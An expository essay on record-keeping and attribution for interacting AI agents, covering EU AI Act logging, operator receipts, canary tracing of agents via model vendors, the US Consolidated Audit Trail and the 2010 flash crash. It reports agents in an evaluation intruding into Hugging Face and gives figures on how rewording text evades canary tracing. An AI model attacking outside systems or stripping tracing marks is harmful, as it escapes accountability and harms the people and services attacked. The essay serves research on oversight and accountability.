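The European Union's AI Act places logging duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market (Article 19), and on deployers, who use it (Article 26). Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance notes, providers must keep the logs under their control, and deployers must keep theirs for at least six months.

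These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, changed their start dates. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products covered by Annex I.

The Act will therefore support deployers' logs for only some agents. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not a program that prices second-hand books. The duties also attach to the AI system, so a marketplace does not acquire them merely because other firms' agents change its data.

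The contents of the logs matter as much as who keeps them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs tend to cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but miss breakdowns between people and AI systems, such as confusion over who was supposed to check what. Indirect interaction leaves a similar gap, because a log can record that an agent called a tool and received $99.83 without recording where the $99.83 came from. The postponement gives European standards bodies time to publish the technical standards for complying with the Act, which could require logs to record the source.

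The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work among more parties. It asks the developers of agents to build logging that captures tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It asks deployers to adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and use them when responding to incidents. But it leaves connecting the logs to whoever operates the orchestration layer. The two booksellers had no such layer, so nobody would be responsible for joining their logs.

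### Two honest logs with nothing to match

The federated design joins logs where two organisations name each other, as in the logs of B-17 and S-3. In an indirect interaction, each deployer records contact only with the shared system, so even if a perfect identity system let investigators identify seller A and seller B, they would have no entry to match.

Logs can mislead even when nobody has falsified them, as in this invented example. Three haulage firms, X, Y and Z, have agents that update a depot's table of free loading bays. Five bays are free. Y's agent books three and correctly changes the number to 2. X's agent then gives up four bays but mistakenly writes 2 again instead of 6. Z's agent reads the 2 and sends four lorries to a more expensive depot, although the first depot had room for all of them.

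The firms' logs read as follows, in order of the times they give:

| Firm | Time (own clock) | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 10:02 | write | 2 |
| Z | 10:05 | read | 2 |
| X | 10:07 | write | 2 |

Firm X's clock was three minutes fast. Its agent wrote the wrong number at 10:04, a minute before firm Z's agent read it, but firm X's log recorded the time as 10:07. An investigator would therefore conclude that firm Z read firm Y's correct figure, and that firm X's mistake came too late to matter. No firm lied, and signatures on all three logs would not have revealed the problem.

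If firm X had kept no log, the investigator would have even less reason to suspect it. Firm Z's log records the number its agent found but not who put it there. The firms could agree to make logging compulsory, but their agreement would not bind an outsider with access to the table. Reid and colleagues note that in open environments identity systems cover only those who choose to adopt them.

### Receipts from the operator

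Supporters of deployer records have a reply. The operator could return a receipt with every read and write, and deployers could copy it into their own logs. At its simplest, a receipt is the name of the item and its version number. For the depot's table, the receipts would be:

| Firm | Time (own clock) | Action | Value | Version on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 10:02 | write | 2 | 41 |
| Z | 10:05 | read | 2 | 42 |
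| X | 10:07 | write | 2 | 42 |

Firm Z read version 42, which firm X wrote. This is a reads-from link, and it holds regardless of the timestamps. The investigator can now see that the lorries went elsewhere after firm Z's agent read firm X's mistaken number.

If firm X has no log, the version numbers show only that firm Z did not read firm Y's entry. The depot could add the writer's pseudonymous identifier to each read receipt, so that firm Z's log would contain "version 42, writer k7". The depot would keep the list linking k7 to firm X, so firm X could no longer hide its write by discarding its own log. The depot should also sign each receipt and include the reader's identifier and the time. Otherwise firm Z could invent a receipt or use someone else's.

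With receipts, the depot has to number the versions and record who wrote each one, but it doesn't have to log every read, because each deployer keeps the evidence of its own reads. Firm Z has good reason to keep its receipts, since it lost money and wants to show which number its agent relied on. A deployer whose agent caused harm after reading something has less reason, and if it throws the receipt away, nobody else has a copy. In the fly book case, seller B could have deleted the receipts that showed its program reading seller A's prices.

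Receipts become longer when a system combines data. The Amazon page for *The Making of a Fly* listed 17 copies, so a program that read the whole page would need 17 version numbers on its receipt. A program that requested only the lowest price would get one figure, but that figure depends on all 17 offers, so its receipt would be incomplete if it listed only the cheapest.

Two of Reid and colleagues' recommendations come close to proposing receipts. For the imaginary mailing list in AI Village, they suggest labelling each change to a shared file with who made it and on what evidence. Agents that found the empty file could then have seen that Claude Sonnet had created it and had no source. They also recommend taint tracing, which tags each piece of data with its origin and carries the tag through every later step. An agent could do something similar by attaching the receipts for what it had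 read to its next write. An investigator would still have to decide whether the agent had really used everything it cited.

The reply makes deployers' logs much more useful, but it gives part of the task back to the operator, because deployers cannot issue version numbers for a table they do not run. A rule requiring deployers to log receipts will therefore work only on systems whose operators provide receipts.

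### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, neither party's records were enough to attribute the attack. Hugging Face detected and contained it and began to reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation the agents were running in. *Who Owns This Agent?* reports that attribution came only when the two investigations connected. The traffic that reached Hugging Face gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible company and ask it to intervene.

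Hugging Face, the operator of the system under attack, had records that could show harmful actions but not whose agents were behind them. OpenAI, the deployer, had records that could identify the agents as its own. This supports the view that investigators need deployers' logs, but it also shows how much depends on the deployer. OpenAI was monitoring its own evaluation and, as the supplier of the model, had records of what the agents had sent to it. A small firm that rents a model from another company might not notice that its agent had attacked anyone.

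The researchers accept that ordinary methods, such as comparing platform records, following payments and using legal powers, can solve individual cases. They are concerned about the number of cases, because each needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents could cause incidents faster than people can finish investigating them.

### Tracing an agent through the company that hosts its model

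The canaries proposed in *Who Owns This Agent?* are meant to shorten that search. The protocol relies on a party that is often neither the deployer nor the operator of the shared system: the vendor, a company that hosts the language model and keeps a log of what each customer's agents send to it. (The researchers use "operator" for the deployer.)

Suppose a chatbot is harassing a company's customers and nobody knows who runs it. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, draws up a list of canaries based on meaning. These are features of a conversation, such as the writer's mood or a habit of phrasing. The list in the researchers' experiment had 30, so there are 142,506 possible sets of five. The investigator secretly picks one set, works its five canaries into messages that the chatbot will read, and notes the time.

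The investigator then sends the five features and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. The vendor searches the text that its models received during that window and lists the sessions that contain enough of the features, for instance three of the five. Each session belongs to a customer's account, so the vendor can warn or suspend that customer, or disclose the customer's identity through a legal process. The vendor runs the search itself, so the investigator does not see unrelated conversations.

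By planting a message, the investigator deliberately creates a reads-from link. The message is the write, the vendor's log contains the read, and the unusual combination of features links the two, as a version number would. This identifies an account whose agent is reading messages now, but the investigator still needs other evidence that the same agent caused the earlier harm.

In the tests with conversations, a search for at least three of five features found 96.4% of the marked sessions and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. At a large vendor, if 10,000 other sessions were active during the window, about 150 would match by chance. A stricter search, for six of nine features, would reduce the false matches to about 20 but would find only 79% of the marked sessions. The vendor therefore has to treat the matches as candidates to review, not as proof against any customer.

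A deployer can also try to remove the features before the text reaches the vendor. Rewording every message reduced the share of marked conversations found from 96.4% to 83.1%. When the researchers simulated a deployer who knew all 30 features and rewrote each one it found, the share fell to 19.2%. The same tactic only reduced the share of marked web pages found from 96.9% to 93.9%, because web pages repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text.

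The protocol also depends on vendors keeping logs and answering requests honestly, and on the investigator knowing where the agent will read next. It cannot trace an agent whose deployer runs the model on its own hardware, because no vendor receives the text.

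## The Consolidated Audit Trail: one record across all US stock exchanges

An exchange's order book, its list of standing offers to buy and sell, is shared state that thousands of traders and trading programs read and change. Brokers often split a customer's order among several exchanges, so no single exchange has a record of all of it. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links reports from every exchange and broker. The linked reports can show an order's path from the customer to the final trade, but they contain very little about what traders looked at before placing their orders.

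### Blue sheets and the first order trails

For decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated trading by sending brokers questionnaires known as "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recounts that an electronic version replaced the paper forms in the late 1980s, when trading volumes were rising fast. Regulators still use the electronic version. A broker's answer gives the security, date, price and amount of each trade, the account and, for customers, a name and address.

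Blue sheets cover only executed trades, so they don't show an investigator the orders that a trader changed, moved to another exchange or cancelled. They therefore omit most of the evidence of *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel, to make other people think demand or supply has changed. Spoofing works by indirect interaction through the order book.

Two settlements with the SEC produced trails that did include orders. The first, in 1996, required the National Association of Securities Dealers, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to build a time-ordered record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares. This Order Audit Trail System later grew to cover all exchange-listed stocks. The second, in 2000, required a group of options exchanges to build a similar trail for options. Neither trail covered the whole market, and according to IFLR's *PRIMER*,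 the stock trail did not require brokers to identify their customers.

To follow an order across markets, regulators had to combine these trails with data from individual exchanges. The formats differed, and regulators could match two sources reliably only if both contained the same key fields, such as an order number. Some sources had no key fields in common, and others had fields too coarse to tell similar events apart. When software could not match the records, staff had to link them by hand. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2025) quotes a 2016 passage in which the agency said that getting the data into a useful format could take from days to months.

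### Twelve years from rule to full operation

The SEC adopted Rule 613 in July 2012, two years after the "flash crash", in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to design a single audit trail together. According to the SEC (2026), the trail is meant to help regulators reconstruct market events, monitor behaviour, analyse markets when making policy, and carry out surveillance and enforcement.

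The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016 and later let brokers begin reporting in five phases. FINRA retired its old order trail in September 2021, once it was satisfied with the accuracy of the new one. On 15 July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the CAT was fully implemented.

The 26 exchanges and FINRA jointly own the company responsible for the CAT, and a processor called FINRA CAT receives and links the data. The system combines the options for keeping a record of agents. Operators report what happens on their exchanges, brokers report what they do with orders, and a public authority requires both to send their records to one place. A broker that trades with its own money is in the position of a deployer, while one that handles customers' orders is an intermediary and may know little about the programs its customers use.

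### What brokers and exchanges report

Each stage of an order has its own type of record. Under the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), a broker must report when it receives or creates an order, sends it on, accepts one from another broker, changes it, cancels it or trades. It must also report which account receives the shares. Exchanges report the orders they accept and what happens to them.

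Firms must send their reports by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so an order placed on a Monday in a week without holidays must be reported by Tuesday morning. Regulators can see the raw data by Wednesday morning, firms have until Thursday morning to correct errors, and the corrected and linked record is due on Tuesday of the following week. The 2025 order compares an earlier, slightly faster timetable with that of the old stock trail, whose data took eight days. The record can help regulators explain a runaway price afterwards, but it arrives too late for them to intervene while the price is moving.

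### One order and its ten records

Suppose a customer asks a broker, ALFA, to buy 500 shares of XYZ for at most $20 each. ALFA sends 300 to Exchange One, which fills them at once, and 200 to Exchange Two, where no one is selling at that price. The customer then cancels the rest. In simplified form, the CAT would receive these records:

| Record | Reported by | Event | Shares | Reporter's own order number | Routing code |
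|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ALFA | New order, account F-204 | 500 | 7001 | |
| 2 | ALFA | Sent to Exchange One | 300 | 7001 | R1 |
| 3 | Exchange One | Accepted from ALFA | 300 | E55 | R1 |
| 4 | Exchange One | Trade | 300 | E55 | |
| 5 | ALFA | Sent to Exchange Two | 200 | 7001 | R2 |
| 6 | Exchange Two | Accepted from ALFA | 200 | K31 | R2 |
| 7 | ALFA | Route cancelled | 200 | 7001 | R2 |
| 8 | Exchange Two | Order cancelled | 200 | K31 | |
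| 9 | ALFA | Order cancelled | 200 | 7001 | |
| 10 | ALFA | Shares placed in account F-204 | 300 | | |

The processor links the first nine records in what the plan calls a "daisy chain". ALFA's order number, 7001, connects all of ALFA's records about the order. The routing code R1 connects ALFA's record of sending 300 shares to Exchange One's record of accepting them. Exchange One's own number, E55, connects the acceptance to the trade. R2 and K31 connect the records for the 200 shares at Exchange Two in the same way. The processor then gives all nine records the same code, the CAT Order ID.

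A shared R1 is not enough to link two records, because another broker might use the same code. The records must also have the same sender, exchange, date, share and *session*, which is the particular connection that ALFA used. Under the specifications, linking does not rely on timestamps or sequence. The records would therefore still link if ALFA's clock were three minutes fast, the same fault that misled the investigator in the haulage firms example.

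Record 10 is outside the chain because the rules do not require firms to link the shares an account receives to particular orders. An investigator can still match it to record 1 by the account code. With blue sheets alone, the investigator would see that the account bought 300 shares, but not that it had ordered 500 or that ALFA had tried a second exchange.

Each transfer from a broker to an exchange appears in two records, one from each side. If ALFA mistakenly reports R7 instead of R1, its record and Exchange One's will both be unmatched, and ALFA will receive an error notice. If ALFA uses the same routing code twice for the same share, exchange, session and day, the processor rejects the links for all the records involved, because the code no longer shows which records belong together.

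A group of trading firms has urged the SEC to end this double reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges, which the group calls duplicative. In the concept release, the SEC asks whether reports from one side alone would be as accurate, and which investigations would become impossible without the other side's. With only Exchange One's report, regulators would still know about the 300 shares that reached it, but they would have no independent check on that report. They could connect the shares to order 7001 only if some other record linked them.

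A missing record can split the chain. If Exchange One's acceptance (record 3) never arrives, nothing links the trade to ALFA's order, and the two pieces get separate codes. In the system's early years, a late record joined only one piece. The processor now attaches it to both and keeps a map of the connections. The 2025 order let the processor make these repairs quarterly instead of weekly, on the grounds that less than 1% of late data needs them. Regulators can ask for a faster rebuild of particular data.

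### From accounts to customers

The CAT also connects accounts that belong to the same customer. ALFA gives each account a lasting code, F-204 in the example, which must differ from the real account number. If the same customer also trades through a second broker, BETA, that broker gives the customer's account its own code, perhaps Q-88. Each broker also converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into an interim code and sends that code to an isolated database, which converts it again into a CAT Customer ID, say C9. Both accounts are linked to C9 because the two brokers start from the same number.

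The method is less reliable for foreign customers. A person who shows a passport to one broker and a national identity card to another may get two customer codes, each covering only part of that person's trading. Since a change in January 2026, the CAT no longer has to collect customers' names, so a regulator that wants to identify C9 has to ask a broker, usually through the blue-sheet system.

If one owner had many agents, as happens on Moltbook, a customer code would group the agents' orders together but would not show which agent placed each order.

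### How investigators use the record

The concept release names spoofing and layering as forms of manipulation that regulators investigate with the CAT. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. Suppose customer C9 wants to buy XYZ cheaply. It places large sell orders through BETA at prices slightly above the market. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. C9 then buys through ALFA and cancels the sell orders at BETA.

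The blue sheets would show this as an ordinary purchase. In the CAT, an investigator could find the large sell orders, see that C9 cancelled them just after buying, and connect the two brokers' records through the customer code. Each exchange could see only the orders on its own book. The New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that its exchanges need the customer codes to carry out their oversight duties effectively.

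In December 2022 the SEC charged an employee of an asset management firm and an associate with front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's large orders. The employee had allegedly tipped off the associate about the firm's coming trades. The SEC put the illegal profits at $47 million or more and said CAT data helped its staff uncover the trading. Such a tip passes outside the market, like the telephone call in Lamport's example, so the CAT can show that one party repeatedly traded just before another, but not why.

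The spoofing example has a similar gap in the record, this time inside the market. The record shows that C9 placed and cancelled the sell orders and that other traders lowered their prices in between, but no entry shows that those traders had seen C9's orders. An investigator has to infer this from the timing, and the reliability of that inference depends on the clocks' accuracy.

### Why the clocks must agree

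A daisy chain can put the events of one order in sequence even if the clocks are wrong. It does not connect that order to one another customer placed in response, so an investigator usually has to compare timestamps to establish which came first.

Brokers therefore have to synchronise their clocks. CertFuel's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, a study guide for a brokers' examination, says computer clocks must be within 50 milliseconds of the official US time, and manual ones within one second. Two brokers' computer clocks can both comply and still differ by 100 milliseconds, if one is fast and the other slow.

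By March 2025, the public feed for US options carried about 243.8 billion quotes on a median day, according to SEC staff figures in the concept release. Spread evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, that is about 10 million quotes a second, or roughly a million in a tenth of a second. The quotes cover many different options, and an investigator would care about only a few of them. But for heavily traded securities, the gap is still long enough to make an effect appear to come before its cause.

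More detailed timestamps do not solve this. Brokers must report electronic events to the millisecond, and the CAT accepts times down to the nanosecond, but extra digits do not correct a clock that is 40 milliseconds off. Sequence numbers help more where they exist. An *alternative trading system*, a private market run by a broker, must attach a number from its matching software to every event it reports. Like the version numbers in the bookseller example, these numbers order events without a clock, but only within that one market.

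### Ten times the expected volume

In the 2016 plan, the CAT's designers expected it to take in more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. It received 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is more than ten times the original estimate and averages about 611 billion events per trading day. The designers also expected the stored data to exceed 29 petabytes, but by 2025 the processor was projecting more than 1,000 petabytes.

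Options account for much of the growth in market data. The public options feed carried about 8.8 billion quotes on a median day in January 2017, and the 2025 figure is nearly 28 times as high. Market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, revise their quotes whenever the price of the underlying share moves, so one change in a share price can lead to many new quotes across the options exchanges.

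To limit costs, the SEC has let the exchanges process and keep less data. Since December 2024 the processor has not had to link options market makers' quotes into life histories. It still collects the quotes, but under changes approved in March 2026 the exchanges may delete them from the CAT after six months, and all other CAT data after three years. The SEC had said the quotes had substantial regulatory value, but judged in 2025 that investigators were unlikely to need them after a year. It noted that it could still request older quotes from the options exchanges, which had to keep their own copies for five years. Investigators then have to collect them from each exchange separately, as they did before the CAT.

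### No record of reading a quote

The specifications for brokers include no event for a trader looking at a price. The quote events record only when firms issue, send, receive, change or cancel quotes. In terms of reads and writes, the CAT is a very detailed log of writes, together with the messages that carried orders between firms.

Brokers do not have to report to the CAT when a trader asks dealers for quotes. They do have to report electronic replies that the trader could act on immediately, including those the trader turned down. They no longer have to report replies that need a further step before a trade can take place, because the SEC granted a permanent exemption in January 2026. CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) announced the removal of eleven types of event to carry out the exemption. If a program asks five dealers for quotes that need this further step and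 chooses one, the CAT will contain the order that follows but not the four rejected prices, so an investigator cannot tell from the CAT whether the program chose the best price.

A few records do contain part of what a record of a read would show. Alternative trading systems must report the best prices on offer across the exchanges at the time of each order event, along with when they captured those prices and which data feed they used. These reports show what the trading system read, not what the trader who placed the order read.

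A stop order stays inactive until the market reaches a price the customer has set, and the firm holding it must report when that happens. The report shows that the order responded to the market, and combining it with the original order shows at what price. But the specifications have no key linking the stop order to the trade or quote that triggered it. If one customer's sale triggers a second customer's stop order, and the resulting sale triggers a third, the CAT records all three orders but not that each triggered the next.

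The closest thing to a reads-from link is in the part of the market where dealers post quotes for shares not listed on an exchange. When an order on one of these quotation systems responds to a specific quote, the system's report includes that quote's identifier, so an investigator can see which quote the order answered. This is stronger evidence than a record that the trader saw the quote, because it shows that the trader also acted on it.

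### What a trader could have seen

For ordinary exchange trading, the best substitute is the public record of prices. Securities information processors combine the exchanges' quotes and trades into public feeds, which the CAT also receives. The original plan required the CAT's own processor to link this data to orders. In December 2020 the SEC temporarily suspended that requirement and relaxed several others. In July 2022 it said the relief was meant to let the exchanges concentrate on other parts of building the system. The 2026 concept release still lists the requirement as lifted.

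An investigator can do some of the linking afterwards. Suppose the public feed shows a new offer of XYZ at $20.00 at 10:00:00.000, and ALFA records its customer's order 30 milliseconds later. The customer could have been responding to the offer. But if ALFA's clock was 40 milliseconds fast, the order really came 10 milliseconds before the offer appeared, so it could not have been a response to it.

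Even with perfect clocks, the public feed shows only which quotes were available, so it cannot establish that the customer's program read a particular one. A quote takes time to reach the program, which takes more time to react. The program may also have used a faster feed that an exchange sells directly, or ignored prices and followed a schedule. The public data can sometimes rule out influence, when an order clearly came before the quote it supposedly answered.

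The volume of data helps explain why nobody logs every read. If the options feed had 1,000 subscribers, logging each quote's delivery to each subscriber would add about 244 trillion entries on a median day, more than the 154 trillion events the CAT took in during all of 2024.

A lighter method would have each order carry the sequence number of the last quote the trader's program had processed. That would add one field to each order instead of a new record for each read, much like the receipts deployers could keep. The quotation systems for unlisted shares already do something similar for orders aimed at a particular quote. A trader could still report a false number, but could not claim to have read a quote that did not yet exist.

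### European venues keep their own records

The European Union places the main record-keeping duty on the operators. Under Article 25 of its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, whoever runs a trading venue must keep data on all orders in its systems for at least five years and make it available to the national regulator. The records stay with each venue, so a regulator that wants to follow a trader across several venues has to request data from each one and combine it, as US regulators did before the CAT.

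The European records include a field for the algorithm, which someone investigating an AI agent would want. A technical standard, RTS 24, requires the venue to record one code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for executing the order. If a trading firm runs two programs, the venue's records can show which one placed an order.

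These codes cover people and algorithms inside the venue's member firms. If a customer's own AI agent decides to buy and sends the order through a broker, the field for the investment decision stays empty, and the record identifies the customer instead. The venue also cannot observe which algorithm made a decision, so it must rely on the code the member supplies.

European clock rules are much tighter than the 50-millisecond tolerance for American brokers. The RTS 25 standard required the fastest venues and high-frequency traders to stay within 100 microseconds of the official time, a limit 500 times tighter. Most other electronic trading had a limit of one millisecond. The EU adopted a replacement standard in 2025. Under RTS 25, the clocks of two high-frequency traders could disagree by at most 200 microseconds, even if they were wrong in opposite directions, so an investigator could put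 far more of their orders in the right sequence than under the American tolerance.

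## Whether a complete record shows who caused a harm

An operator's log is worth its cost only if people can use it to explain harms and decide who should answer for them. To blame a harm on a value in shared data, an investigator has to establish three things:

- *Receipt*: the agent obtained the value from the shared system.
- *Use*: the value changed what the agent did.
- *But-for cause*, as lawyers call it: without the value, the harm would not have happened.

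An agent can receive and use mistaken information without that information being a but-for cause of the harm. In the depot example, firm Z's agent read firm X's mistaken number and therefore sent its lorries to a more expensive depot. But suppose a flood closed the cheaper depot an hour later. The lorries would have had to go elsewhere anyway, so the mistake was not a but-for cause of the extra expense.

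An operator that logs what each agent reads can prove that an agent received a piece of information. If the agents interact over repeated rounds, as in the fly book case, the operator can also provide strong evidence that the agent used it. But-for cause is much harder to show. It requires that the harm would not have happened without the agent's action, which depends on what everyone else would have done if the agent had acted differently. Financial markets are a good test because regulators investigating crashes have had unusually detailed records.

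### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. All E-mini trading takes place on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so a single operator had the complete record. The contract lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes that afternoon. Share prices fell with it, and most recovered within half an hour.

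The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staffs published preliminary findings after twelve days (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010, *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*). Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) describes the data behind those findings: prices, times and volumes for over 19 billion traded shares, and the best bid and offer on each exchange at every millisecond of the day for more than 7,800 securities. The final report, which also drew on interviews with traders, came out on 1 October, almost five months after the crash.

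The report traced the crash to one large automated sale in an already unsettled market. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that this created a loop in which selling raised the volume and higher volume made the program sell faster. For every 10,000 extra contracts that other traders passed among themselves, the program's target rose by 900 contracts.

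High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, first bought many of the contracts, then began reselling them. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other traders bought futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

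The traders influenced one another through the order book, as the two booksellers did through their product page. The investigators had an excellent record of writes, meaning orders and trades, but no record of which programs had read which prices.

### What the account data showed

The exchange also gave the CFTC a record of every E-mini trade, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used this record in *The Flash Crash* to study over 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They identified short-term traders by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so that conduct during the crash could not affect the grouping. They called the 16 most active of these accounts "High Frequency Traders".

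Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale. Kirilenko and colleagues also compared changes in the accounts' holdings with changes in price, second by second, and found that the relationship did not change significantly as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, however, the 16 accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further.

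The study shows that these traders could not absorb the sale and did not suddenly abandon their usual way of trading. It does not show how far prices would have fallen without them. The researchers did not infer causes from the relationship between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. They also had no data on orders that never led to a trade.

In a May 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. In the published abstract, they say only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. Both statements could be true, since traders who behave as usual can still deepen a fall. But only the draft makes a causal claim, which is much harder to establish from a list of trades.

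### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused a second seller, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it. Sarao, who traded from London, had placed large E-mini sell orders at prices slightly above the market. The authorities said this was spoofing because he never meant to trade at those prices.

The lead came from another trader, a whistleblower who had studied that day's order data and reported the suspicious pattern to the CFTC. The exchange's public data does not identify traders, so linking the orders to Sarao required account records.

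Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, judged that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that the large sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain it. They examined, millisecond by millisecond, every change to the ten price levels that the exchange published on each side of the order book. The official report's summary figures had not accurately shown the imbalance Sarao was accused of creating. The fuller data did show a large excess of sell orders at prices some distance from the market, but on the days they tested, such distant imbalances had little or no relationship with later price movements.

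Experts for the government had reached the opposite conclusion, that imbalances far from the market price had significant effects on prices. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out one way Sarao might have mattered. If some programs tracked these distant imbalances, his orders could have caused them to leave the market.

A log of reads would not settle that dispute. The exchange published all ten levels in one feed, so the log would show that many programs had received Sarao's orders along with everything else. Nobody outside the trading firms knows whether the programs used them.

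A log of which data each firm read would help researchers test another possible cause of the crash, delayed trade reports. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same share index, began to reach the public late at about the moment the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether frantic trading had caused the delay or the delay had driven traders away. If records showed which firms relied on the delayed feed, researchers could check whether those firms withdrew sooner than firms with faster data.

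Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. Prosecutors could prove spoofing from his orders and intentions without proving that he caused the crash.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Investigators had more detailed data for a similar event in the market for US government debt. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the 10-year Treasury note fell from 2.02% to 1.86% and then climbed back to 1.99%, with no news to explain it. The staffs of five agencies published their findings on the episode nine months later in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015).

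The staff obtained trade and order data from the main electronic markets for Treasury notes and futures, with codes or names identifying participants. The timestamps were precise enough to reconstruct the order books at least to the millisecond. They also obtained data for 16 other days, four volatile and twelve ordinary, to see what was unusual about 15 October.

No single cause was apparent. The staff found several conditions that probably contributed:

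- the volume of trading reached a record;
- high-speed trading firms offered smaller quantities;
- banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and for a time offered almost nothing for sale in part of the market.

The comparison days helped weaken some explanations. For instance, several large trades preceded the sharpest moves, but trades of that size also occurred on the other days. The analysis did not suggest that any large trade or order directly caused the swing during the twelve minutes. The staff also found an unusual number of cancelled orders and of trades in which one firm was both buyer and seller, but could not say whether either contributed.

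This record was also incomplete, since it left out trading between dealers and their customers, as well as related markets such as interest-rate swaps. A cause could lie there. But the staff knew who had traded, and when, in the markets that largely set the price, and they still could not name a culprit, possibly because there wasn't one.

### Three ways attribution fails

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to identify the agent that caused an outcome. Better logs help with each to a different degree.

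One is missing or fragmented records. This is what happened to the haulage firms, and an operator's version numbers would repair it.

The record may also be complete while the decisive step is hard to find. Reid and colleagues treat this too as a matter of better record-keeping. That seems too hopeful, because more detail does not by itself separate a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a collection of simulated attacks on AI agents. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an outside service, but the designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks whose route the researchers could classify, so the first figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, if 85% of a marketplace's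 absurd prices were set after an agent read seller A's offer, but so were 85% of its ordinary prices, that would be little evidence that the offer caused the absurd ones.

More than one step may also be decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have rescued the task, and chooses the earliest when several qualify. This gives a benchmark a single right answer, but a court would have no reason to assume that whoever erred first deserves all the blame.

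The remaining failure is what Reid and colleagues call *diffuse causation*, in which harm results from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. A full price history could help economists establish that margins rose, but there may be no single price change that caused the increase. Reid and colleagues say that in such cases only the participating agents as a group can be held responsible. Investigators can use better logs to identify the members of that group, but not to trace the harm to one decisive step.

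### Running events again without one step

The direct way to test for a but-for cause is *counterfactual replay*, which means restoring the situation just before an event, changing one thing, and letting everything run again. An exchange can do part of this by deleting an order from its records and recalculating the trades, because its matching rules are fixed.

Suppose three buyers each want 100 shares, at $20.00, $19.99 and $19.98. Trader C sells 200 shares to the two highest bidders, and trader D then sells 100 at $19.98. If the exchange reruns the sequence without C's order, D gets $20.00. So C's sale cost D two cents a share, provided that everyone else would still have placed the same orders. But D's program may have sold only because C's sale had pushed the price down.

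Investigators can predict some of these responses because they follow a stated rule, as did a stop order held by the exchange and the program that sold 9% of the previous minute's volume. They cannot predict the responses of most traders in the flash crash because, as Aldrich and colleagues explain, analysts have no access to the trading algorithms and cannot reproduce the decisions of the people involved. In the group's simulation, a large sale sets off a crash, but this shows only that such a sale could have caused the flash crash.

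The fly book is an exception because Michael Eisen worked out both sellers' rules, so anyone can rerun the spiral with a change. The results below start with seller B's price at $135 and run for 51 rounds:

| Change | Seller B's final price |
|---|---|
| None | about $24.9 million |
| Seller B misses one price update | about $19.7 million |
| Seller A never goes above $200 | $254.12 |
| Seller B never goes above $200 | $200.00 |

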